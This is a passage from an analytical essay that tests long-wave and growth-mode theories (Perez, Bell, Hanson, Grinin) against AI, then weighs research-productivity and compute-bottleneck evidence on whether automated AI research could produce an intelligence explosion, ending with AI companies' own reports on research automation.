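| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel announces its microprocessor | 55 so far |

Each revolution spreads through the economy in what Perez calls a great surge of development, which has two halves of two or three decades each. In the first half, installation, financiers pour money into new firms and infrastructure while old industries decline. The gap between rich and poor widens, and share prices rise above real values until the bubble bursts. A turning point follows, in which recession and unrest push governments to write new rules.

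In the second half, called deployment, businesses spread the technology through the whole economy. If governments have chosen well, this brings a "golden age", such as the boom after the Second World War. Eventually markets fill up, profits come under pressure, and investors look for something radically new.

Perez and Kurzweil both see technology as a succession of S-curves, but the intervals between curves keep shrinking only in Kurzweil's account. If Perez's dates are right, the pace of fundamental change has been roughly steady for 250 years, which counts against the claim that it is accelerating. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only four completed intervals and the starting dates are a matter of judgement. The first three intervals do get shorter, so someone using her method in 1908 could have concluded that change was accelerating.

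### Plastics, steel and electricity

Perez places AI inside the fifth surge, as a possible third chapter after the microprocessor and the internet. Her closest comparison is with plastics and other synthetic materials, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. In the 1930s nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber began to spread to every industry. They changed production methods, displaced many skills and wrecked the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. But all this happened within an economy that already ran on oil and assembly lines. She argues that AI is similar because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors.

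This argument is flawed because every new technology depends on older ones. Perez treats electricity as part of the age of steel because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. But cars also needed cheap steel, and she assigns them to a separate revolution.

Perez's definition is a better test than dependence, but the answer is less certain. Someone who thinks AI has begun a new revolution could argue that machine reasoning is becoming the cheap input every industry uses, and that data centres are the new infrastructure. Perez could fairly reply that no connected family of new industries has yet appeared around them.

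She also allows that while some technologies blend into the surge in which they appear, as plastics did, others prepare the next one. Bessemer steel emerged in the 1860s, midway through the railway age, and became the key material of the third surge. Electricity and the early computers of the 1950s and 1960s were also forerunners. Perez thinks AI could likewise lay the groundwork for a sixth revolution, perhaps in biotechnology or nanotechnology. Even if she is right about where AI belongs today, her account leaves open the question that matters most to forecasters, which is whether AI will blend into the current surge, like nylon, or prepare the next one, like steel.

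### Container ships and other late arrivals

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor who uses Perez's scheme, thinks AI arrived near the end of the surge it belongs to. In a 2025 essay for Colossus, he compares it with the shipping container. The first container ship sailed in 1956, fifteen years before the microprocessor. The savings were obvious, and when the idea began to look workable around 1965, every large shipping line entered the business. Competition then drove down profits, and Neumann can find only two people who became rich from containers themselves. Sea freight became much cheaper from about 1980, and most of the benefit went to companies that shipped goods, such as IKEA.

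The microprocessor took established firms by surprise. Hobbyists built personal computers before anyone had a clear use for them, and *The New York Times* mentioned the machines only four times in 1976. Neumann sees no such surprise with AI. Large technology companies adopted it immediately, and most experimenters have to use models that those companies control. He would expect a new surge if people could build and train a language model on a laptop and use it however they liked.

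Neumann asks who will make money from AI, not how large its effects will be. He grants that shipping containers transformed the world economy and opened the modern era of globalisation. A technology can evidently arrive late in a surge, disappoint its investors and still have enormous effects.

The futurist Andrew Curry makes a similar case in *AI might be the end of the digital wave* (2025), published in his newsletter Just Two Things. He cites three signs from the strategy writer Nicolas Colin that the wave may be ending. Funding for start-ups collapsed in 2022, perhaps for structural reasons. ChatGPT came from a company backed by Microsoft's computing power, whereas a new surge would have begun in somebody's garage. And digital technology has already reached most of the sectors where it can plausibly work.

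Colin compares AI with lean production, which made mass production more efficient in the 1970s without replacing it. Curry adds the example of British motorways of that period, which led to out-of-town superstores when the car was already an old invention. He revised the piece in April 2026. According to daily.dev's summary, *AI could be the end of the digital wave*, the new version keeps the three indicators and adds falling profit margins at companies such as the software firm Notion.

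The first two indicators are not very reliable. Whatever happened to start-ups in 2022, Neumann was complaining three years later about the money pouring into AI. A surge can also start with heavy spending and publicity. Perez dates the third surge from the opening of a large steelworks, and the second from the trials of the *Rocket*, a public contest that drew thousands of spectators. Curry also cites a survey in which only 8 per cent of people would pay for AI voluntarily, but Neumann treats the low demand for personal computers in the early 1970s as typical of the start of a surge.

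Colin's remark about saturation is more interesting because he draws two conflicting conclusions. He says that the sectors still to be digitised, including health care, education and government, may mark the natural limits of computing, but also that AI is taking computing into sectors that had resisted it. If AI succeeds there, those sectors were not natural limits. Neumann estimates that professional, financial and creative services, together with health care and education, make up between a third and a half of world output. A final stage that transformed all of them could matter more than the earlier stages.

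### The turning point that keeps moving

Perez, Neumann and Curry agree that AI belongs to the present surge but disagree about how far the surge has gone. Perez places AI near the middle, where plastics came in an earlier surge, and hopes for a golden age of digital technology. Neumann and Curry place it near the end, where shipping containers came, and expect modest returns until a new technology emerges. All three use the same scheme, but it has not helped much in settling where the present falls.

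According to Thompson, the introduction to Perez's 2002 book presented the dot-com crash as the turning point. In March of that year, the economist W. Brian Arthur applied the theory and concluded that the golden age had yet to come, as Perez quotes him on her page *In the press*. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, met Perez in 2005 and has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin. She has consistently told him that neither the dot-com crash nor the housing crash brought the financial correction that must come before deployment.

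Perez (2017), in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, still placed the world at the turning point and compared the moment with the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s. In 2019 she wrote that there had been two frenzies and no golden age. By 2024 she thought digital technology had brought the world to the threshold of a golden age, and in the 2025 interview she still described it as a future possibility.

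In 2022 Perez offered six reasons for the delay of the golden age. Her summary in *Articles and Blogs* attributes three to the nature of the revolution and three to its context, mainly China and a global financial system detached from production. Curry's *Waiting for the political benefits of the digital revolution* (Just Two Things, 2022) lists all six, including the replacement of mental labour, the late arrival of the infrastructure and the age of the politicians in charge. Each reason is plausible, but Perez proposed them after the golden age had failed to arrive on time.

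The present surge began with the microprocessor 55 years ago. Perez writes that it has lasted much longer than earlier revolutions, but the first and fourth surges ran for 58 and 63 years, measured from one starting event to the next. Its golden age, however, is unusually late. The Victorian boom began in 1850, 21 years after the *Rocket*, and the post-war boom came about 40 years after the Model T.

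Even the earlier dates are somewhat flexible. In 2017 Perez placed the golden age of the steel surge in the late 1890s and 1900s. In 2025 she gave it the usual dates of the Belle Époque, 1871 to 1914, which would make it start four years before the surge itself.

Curry's simpler explanation is that deployment began on schedule after the dot-com crash but did not bring a golden age. He points out that earlier deployment phases were not golden either. British workers faced wage suppression and social unrest between 1797 and 1829, and there was extreme inequality and violent industrial conflict from 1893 to 1908. Political reform came only around the end of each period.

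This makes the timing fit, but it also makes the scheme much less informative, because deployment no longer implies shared prosperity. Deployment should at least mean that the technology is spreading through the whole economy, yet the weak productivity growth that Gordon found in America after 2004 is hard to reconcile with a deployment phase that is well under way.

### What would refute the scheme

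Readers can fit AI into Perez's history in opposite ways. Battelle Media's *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025) observes that AI must be the next revolution if the internet revolution is complete, but that under the same framework it could be another step in the internet's deployment. The continued absence of a golden age would not refute Perez either, because she has never claimed that one is guaranteed. In her account, it depends on what governments choose to do. Curry calls the model a heuristic rather than a law, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

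This view could still fail some tests if its proponents committed to dates. The longest gap between two of Perez's starting events is 63 years, so a successor to the microprocessor should appear by about 2034. In 2022 Curry forecast one for the late 2020s, most likely in biology or materials. But he added that nobody would know what it was until afterwards, so it is hard to say when his forecast has failed.

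Another test comes from *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, where Perez (2021) says that a new revolution forms only when the previous one is exhausted. Three years later she wrote that the digital revolution was still in the middle of its spread. If AI produced a full cluster of new industries within the next few years, with their own cheap input and infrastructure, one of those statements would have to be wrong. She could reply that AI had been a forerunner, like Bessemer steel, but that would explain where the new cluster came from without explaining why it had formed so early.

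A series of revolutions only a few years apart would do more damage. Perez attributes the rhythm of the surges to human behaviour under capitalism, not to the technologies themselves. Managers who have succeeded with old methods resist new ones, but investors are not tied to any particular technology and move on without them.

In 2017 she also conceded that the first four revolutions replaced muscle power while the present one replaces brain power, so it might be the first of a second set. Her main objection to restarting the count was that only the early industrial revolution would then be comparable, leaving very little to learn from history. That may make her scheme more useful, but it isn't evidence that the scheme is true. If machines took over much of the inventing, investing and managing, the human habits behind the half-century rhythm would matter less. Four surges in which people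 did all of that work cannot show how long the next one would take.

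## The view that information technology begins a post-industrial era

Other writers think computers began a new era, as different from the industrial era as that was from the agricultural era. They disagree about what makes it new, and many do not expect a singularity.

### Bell's post-industrial society

The American sociologist Daniel Bell gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), which describes three main changes. Most people would work in services, such as health and education, instead of making goods. Professional and technical workers would replace industrialists as the leading class. Innovation would come from theoretical knowledge, so universities and research institutes would matter as much as business firms once had.

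Krishan Kumar, in *Prophecy and Progress* (1978), replied that the first two trends continue industrialism. Employment in English services had grown faster than in manufacturing since about 1750, and much faster since 1850. In the United States, farming's share of the workforce fell from 38 to 4 per cent between 1900 and 1970, and services' share rose from 24 to 61 per cent, while industry's stayed at around a third. The shift was therefore mostly from farms to services, with no mass departure from factories. Kumar added that industrial workers had never been a majority anywhere except England.

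He also thought Bell's school idealised office work. Most white-collar workers were clerks, usually women, doing routine jobs. Firms were reorganising offices as they had reorganised factories, by splitting up tasks, centralising typists in pools and letting machines set the pace.

Later figures contradict Kumar on one point. In a 1999 foreword, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Daniel Bell on the Post-Industrial Society*, Bell reports that manufacturing's share of American workers had fallen from 26 to 15 per cent in 25 years. But Kumar had already explained how such a decline could happen without a new era beginning. Output per worker rises faster in factories than in services, so factories need a smaller share of the workforce, as farms did before them.

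Bell's best answer is about the source of innovation rather than headcounts. In *Welcome to the post-industrial society*, Bell (1976) identified this source as the main difference and thought it was shifting from "random" inventions to codified theory. Thomas Edison found a filament for his light bulb by trying one material after another, whereas the physicists who built the first transistor in 1947 relied on the quantum theory of solids. Kumar fairly objects that higher spending on research does not prove that theory has become more important, but the transistor is better evidence than the spending figures.

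Bell identified a real change but dated it too late. It came gradually and began well inside the industrial era. German chemists were using theory to design synthetic dyes in the nineteenth century, and radio grew out of James Clerk Maxwell's equations of the 1860s. The change also does not imply acceleration. An economy can depend heavily on theorists and still grow slowly, as happened in the productivity slowdown that Gordon describes, which was just beginning when Bell's book appeared.

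### Machines for mental work

A stronger modern argument is that computers replace mental work, whereas industrial machines mostly replaced muscle. An engine that can pump water or turn a loom can't design a better engine. Inventing is mental work, so computers can speed up the development of new technologies, including better computers, far more directly than steam could.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the comparison popular in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argue that digital technology is doing for mental power what the steam engine did for muscle. They expect rapid progress because computing improves exponentially, digital information costs almost nothing to copy, and inventors can combine existing inventions in new ways. Inventors can form n(n − 1)/2 different pairs from n inventions, so doubling the number of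 inventions from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Most pairs are useless, however, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee follow the economist Martin Weitzman in treating the search for good ones as the real limit on growth.

Another of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's arguments is weaker because it depends on an arbitrary starting date. They use an old story in which an inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on, and the quantities become absurd in the second half of the board. Counting a doubling every eighteen months from 1958, they calculate that computing entered the second half in 2006. Starting the count ten years earlier would give 1996, because an exponential has no halfway point or knee.

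The comparison with muscle is a good reason to think computing might differ in kind from earlier technologies, but it does not show that the difference has already appeared. Computers took over arithmetic and filing in the 1950s without taking over invention, and much of their work had previously been done by the clerks Beniger describes. Even machines that could invent would set off runaway progress only if discoveries did not get harder too quickly. Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not predict a singularity.

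The technology investor Martin Bruncko makes a more modest case for a new era in the World Economic Forum's *Beyond the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2015). He counts the information revolution as the third great economic revolution, after farming and industry. In his view, industry made individual producers more efficient, whereas information improves how they deal with one another by helping buyers find the best supplier and travellers find an empty room. These gains are large but limited, because better information can add little once nearly all the empty rooms are filled.

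### Grinin's cybernetic revolution

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, predict a new era that will first accelerate and then slow down. They divide the past 40,000 years into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and the "scientific-cybernetic" system that began in the 1950s. Each system has six phases, and a given phase takes up a similar share of every system's length. The first phase, for example, always takes 28 to 34 per cent. Because the first phase of the present system lasted from 1955 to 1995, they infer that the whole system will last until about 2090.

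Grinin and colleagues argue that progress has been slow since the 1990s because people have mainly been spreading and improving existing inventions. They expect a new acceleration to begin in the 2030s, probably in medicine, and lead to systems that regulate themselves with little human involvement. They expect progress to slow again towards the end of the century. They attribute much of both the acceleration and the later slowdown to ageing. Older populations will first create demand for medical technology and labour-saving machines, and their pension funds will help pay for them. Later, when old people make up a very large part of every society, their conservatism will hold innovation back.

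To measure the pace of change, they divide 1 by the length of each phase in years. They then fit a hyperbola:

V(t) = 3.32 / (2106 − t)

V is the number of new phases per year. The formula gives about 0.044 for 2030, or one phase every 23 years, and V reaches infinity in 2106. Grinin and colleagues treat 2106 as the latest point by which the old pattern must have given way to a slower one, and they do not expect anything infinite to happen. Their "singularity" is therefore nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's.

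The fit is close, but it gives little independent support to the forecast. When they used only the phases that had ended, the formula reached infinity in 2018. The later date depends on four more phases whose lengths they predicted from their own theory. They also chose the boundaries between past phases, much as Modis chose his milestones.

Their explanation for the final slowdown depends on people remaining the main inventors. An ageing population might resist new products, but it would not make machine researchers less productive. The forecast is still a useful example because it describes a new era in detail without anything Good or Vinge would have recognised as a singularity.

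### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson defines an era by its growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fits three exponential curves, one for each period of steady growth, to estimates of world output since two million BC.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | – |
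| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 |

Hanson estimates the speed of a fourth mode by assuming that the next jump will resemble an earlier one. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. If the next mode is 144 times faster, output will double every 2.3 weeks (329/144), and if it is 246 times faster, every 1.3 weeks (329/246). At the slower rate, the economy would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

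The timing of the next growth mode is less definite. Foraging and farming each raised world output by a factor of a few hundred before a faster mode replaced them. Industry has already raised it by more than that, so by this rule the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson also suggests that a new mode might appear suddenly because some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. A new mode can then exist on a small scale long before it affects the economy as a whole. Around 1750, when the world economy took roughly a century to double, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every fifteen years. This fits Bell's emphasis on knowledge, though Hanson calls the evidence weak. Computer hardware, which has doubled every year or two for decades, could be a similar early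 sign. But Hanson adds that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

The arithmetic rests on very few cases, since only two of the jumps are between economies. Hanson adds a third by comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, but he acknowledges that brains are not directly comparable with output. The foraging rate depends on two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

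The result also depends on the choice of curves. Hanson's other version adds up four exponentials, the last two doubling every 58 and every 15 years, and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. But its jumps vary much more in size, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Doubling every four years would still mean growth of 19 per cent a year, several times faster than any rate the world economy has sustained, but the change would be more like industrialisation than the end of the human era.

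The computer scientist Hal Finney raised a related objection in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), a message to a mailing list. He doubted that industry could keep doubling output every 6.3 years and thought 15 years more reasonable. Hanson argued that the world was still midway through a slow transition and had not yet reached the full industrial rate. In his preferred version, growth at the crossover date is the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.7 per cent a year in 2020, and should keep rising after that. World output has been growing at closer to 3 per cent. The findings of Jones and colleagues on additive growth also cast doubt on whether industry has a fixed percentage growth rate.

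If industry's true doubling time is 15 years, the jump from farming was only about 61-fold, and the same method gives a next doubling time of between three and thirteen weeks. The corrected forecast is therefore almost as dramatic. Its main weakness is that it assumes another jump of similar size. The two past jumps show that the world economy's growth rate can rise enormously, and someone in 1700 who assumed that farming's rate would last forever would have been badly wrong. But two jumps are too few to establish a rule about the size or date of the next one. In the abstract of his final version (2000), Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

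### What a technology would have to do

The growth modes do not explain how any particular invention could make the economy grow so fast. Hanson had considered that question in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), using a simple model of saving and investment. With a standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, the model gives

growth of total output = s(p − n) / (i − s)

Here s is the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, and capital includes skills as well as machines. The term p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 per cent a year, and n is population growth, which was 1.4 per cent in 1995. The last term, i, is the share of an investment's return that goes to the investor rather than to others, such as firms that copy a new idea. Hanson sets i at 0.5 and estimates s at 0.34, which gives growth of 3.4 per cent. As s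 approaches i, the bottom of the fraction shrinks and growth rises steeply, to 14 per cent when s is 0.45 and 78 per cent when it is 0.49.

People will save that much only if investments pay extremely well, because those who expect to be far richer next year have less reason to save now. For growth of 78 per cent, even the least attractive investment that anyone makes would have to return 160 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent in 1995. Hanson therefore sets three conditions for explosive growth:

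1. Investments must on balance benefit people other than the investor.
2. Saving must stay very close to the level i.
3. The return on the worst investment that people still make must become very large.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Growth rises only if the technology improves nearly every kind of investment. If it makes only a few kinds of project hugely profitable, rivals spend the extra profit racing to be first. In Hanson's example, almost free electricity generation would change the economy little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Computers faced a similar obstacle in 1998, because few people understood both the machines and the work they were meant to do, and training more took a long time.

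Hanson concluded that no technology so far had met the conditions. His argument explains well why cheap computing alone did not transform growth. It also suggests that a machine able to do most human work might, because almost every investment needs human labour and such a machine could raise the return on nearly all of them. In the growth-modes paper, Hanson cites his own model of such an economy, in which output doubles in a year or less. A technology that left even one essential kind of work to people might not meet the third condition.

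Hanson also described a slower route to explosive growth, through the combined effect of ordinary technologies rather than a single breakthrough. In his model, the ratio s/i had risen from 13 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would approach 100 per cent around 2150, and growth would become explosive. But the ratio equals total growth divided by the sum of p and growth in income per head, so slower population growth lowers it. Population now grows by less than 1 per cent a year and total output by about 3 per cent, which puts the ratio at about 60 per cent. The trend has therefore reversed since Hanson wrote.

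### Four combinations

Whether computers come at the end of the industrial era or begin a new one does not settle whether there will be a singularity. Either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second.

Neumann expects a late stage with no singularity. He compares AI to the shipping container and thinks it will complete the present surge. Hanson's route to 2150 is a late stage followed by a singularity, in which the industrial economy keeps accumulating technology until growth becomes explosive. The reversal of the trend makes this unlikely but not incoherent. In another scenario of the same type, chip factories and data centres, the last major works of industry, would produce a machine that can design its successor. Chalmers's argument requires only such a machine, and it applies equally whichever era the factories belong to.

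Bell expects a new era without a singularity, as do Grinin and colleagues. Theory reorganises society in Bell's account and self-regulating systems do so in Grinin and colleagues', but in both people still set the pace. Hanson's fourth growth mode combines a new era with a singularity in the weak sense, a burst of change faster than industrialisation. Growth within the mode would still be steady and finite. Vinge expected a new era with a stronger form of singularity, in which superhuman minds would end the human era.

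Some of this independence comes from how differently these writers define an era. Bell defines it by the source of innovation, so the post-industrial era could begin without any change in growth. Hanson defines it by the growth rate, so no new era has begun yet, and when one does it will by definition bring a burst of growth. Someone can consistently agree with Bell that science now drives invention and with Hanson that the world economy is still in its industrial mode.

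Whether information technology begins a post-industrial era affects which evidence forecasters should use. If it does, they could rely less on the record of steam and electricity and would need direct evidence about machines, such as how much research machines can do.

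## Whether machine researchers can outrun the rising difficulty of research

An intelligence explosion requires machine researchers to multiply or improve faster than research gets harder. In the growth model described earlier, that happens when r, the returns to research, is above 1. The record of past research allows rough estimates of r for chips, software and the whole economy. AI companies also now use AI in much of their research, which provides some direct evidence.

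### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known measurements of how much harder research has become. They define

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the average pay of graduates, so it includes spending on laboratories and gives more weight to highly paid scientists. If a team of fixed size could keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate, research productivity would not change.

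For computer chips it fell steeply. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues added up the spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. The result depends on whose spending counts. It is 8-fold if each firm's research counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and 26-fold on a broader definition. Their 2017 working paper reports similar declines elsewhere:

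| Field | Fall in research productivity, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| Chips | 6.8 |
| Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5 |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | about 5 |
| Individual firms, on average | about 10 |
| Whole American economy since the 1930s | 5.1 |

The last row is evidence against a possible reply from defenders of Kurzweil's law, that new fields take over as old ones are exhausted. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity has fallen by somewhat less than half. Research productivity in the whole economy is therefore down by a factor of 41, so new fields have not made up for the exhaustion of old ones. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study by Böing and Hünermund that extends the finding beyond the United States.

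The measurements overstate the rise in research effort if early budgets are missing from the records, though Bloom and colleagues took care to include firms that have since disappeared. They also assume that researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), but note that even halving the growth of research effort would leave a clear decline in research productivity. For chips, the 18-fold rise in effort would become roughly 4-fold.

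### Difficulty per year and difficulty per doubling

Thorstad uses the chip figure as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it also provides the best historical case for one. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold gain. Over the same period the research needed for each doubling rose only 18-fold. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have far outpaced the rising difficulty, and progress would have accelerated. Progress stayed steady because the researchers were human, and making better chips did not increase their number.

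When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, in continuously compounded rates, r is 35 per cent divided by 6.8 per cent, or about 5. For the whole economy, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year. Gordon's figures imply that total factor productivity grew by about 1.2 per cent a year over much the same period, so r is about 0.3.

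Research productivity therefore fell at similar yearly rates in a field with a very high r and in an economy with a very low one. The yearly fall depends partly on how fast research effort expands. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it was steep in chips because the industry increased its effort so quickly. The potential for an explosion depends on how much harder research gets with each doubling of the technology, which is β in the growth model. An r of 5 for chips does not mean that machines could set off an explosion there, since new chips need factories as well as designs. The economy's r of 0.3 suggests that automating research would not by itself make overall productivity grow explosively, which agrees with the evidence for additive growth.

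### Estimates for software

An intelligence explosion is most plausible in AI software, where progress adds machine researchers. The usual measure of the software's efficiency is the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

Erdil and colleagues describe one way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of this output by the growth rate of the research that went into it. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of measures, because research can mean money spent or people employed, and those may grow at different rates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, reports that Erdil and colleagues found values of r of about 1.25 for software in several fields, including computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* combines this with a λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. If that range is centred on 0.32,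 r could be between about 0.4 and 4.

Even if 1.25 is exactly right, the acceleration would be gentle. With those values of λ and β, each doubling takes about 95 per cent as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take 7.9 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 10 times if there were no acceleration.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. But they draw heavily on estimates by Erdil's co-author Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues, so their conclusion is not an independent measurement.

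Cunningham and colleagues make a fresh estimate from recent data. They take the efficiency of AI algorithms to triple every year. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples every year as well, which makes r equal to 1. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress. Keeping their assumption about research effort, these imply very different values of r:

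| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Basic training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Basic training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing, and they vary too widely to tell whether r is above or below 1. It is also unclear what counts as research effort. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that computing counts, research effort is now growing more than threefold a year, and r is lower than the table suggests.

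The difference between the first two rows points to a deeper problem. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose estimates these are, found that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is the capability of a model, A the quality of its algorithms and T the computing used to train it. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, A soon catches up, and further improvements to the algorithms do not raise C. If capability works this way, an r measured while companies were increasing training computing four- or fivefold a year would be of little use for predicting how software improves on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, less pessimistically, that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large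 training runs because they expected more chips, and might otherwise have found different ones.

### Ideas still need testing

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research consists largely of experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other preliminary work. A million machine researchers sharing the same chips might produce far more ideas than they could test.

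How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of chips to researchers when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips. Let E be the computing available for experiments and L the amount of thinking that people and machines put in. If the two matter equally at the start, research effort R is

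R = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what happens to R if E stays at 1 while L grows:

| Amount of thinking (L) | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 | 1 |
| no limit | no limit | 2 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double research effort, and when σ is close to 0 it adds nothing. At these low values, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips fails even if r is well above 1.

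Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using changes in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, chips and researchers are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, and it gives a σ of about zero. In the 2026 paper, which they worked on with Cunningham, they call the findings inconclusive.

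The disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better algorithms not only improve the models but also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run a growing number of experiments each year. That advantage disappears if a new method has to be tried at full scale before anyone can trust it. Gundlach's finding is some evidence for the second view, because it implies that small experiments can mislead researchers about what works in large models. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

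A shortage of chips would also not stop progress completely, because companies keep buying more of them, partly with revenue from better AI. The pace of AI research would instead depend on how fast the supply of chips grows. That growth is very fast now, but it depends on factories and power stations.

People can be a bottleneck too. Tadepalli calculates the most that research capacity could reach if computing were unlimited but machines could do only a share α of research tasks:

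maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, L is the number of human researchers and σ measures how well one research task can replace another. Suppose machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks. Capacity can then rise at most tenfold if the tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0), as in the earlier bottleneck example, and at most a hundredfold if σ is 0.5. If machines can do 99 per cent of the tasks, these limits become a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. The limit therefore rises steeply as machines take over the last few tasks.

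### Reports from inside the companies

By 2026 the debate drew on current evidence as well as history. AI companies were reporting that models did much of their research, but most of the evidence came from the companies themselves.

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which says that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes from the eightfold figure that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that a line of code was still worth as much as before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). That is a large assumption, because language models can easily write long code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

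Surveys and trials suggest smaller gains. In a survey that METR published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people judge these gains. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR repeated the trial late that year and reported in February 2026 that returning participants worked 18 per cent faster with AI and new ones 4 per cent faster, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the trial.

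Faster programming speeds up only part of research. In September, Anthropic announced that its Claude model "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is the company's own assessment, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

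Well-defined tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and Anthropic has since released better models, but the results fit what Cunningham and colleagues found in the companies' technical reports. Models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, where a score immediately shows whether an attempt worked, but they often failed at complex debugging.

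Anthropic tested its own models' judgement by comparing their decisions with those of human researchers at points in real projects. In April, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

### An outside look at Anthropic

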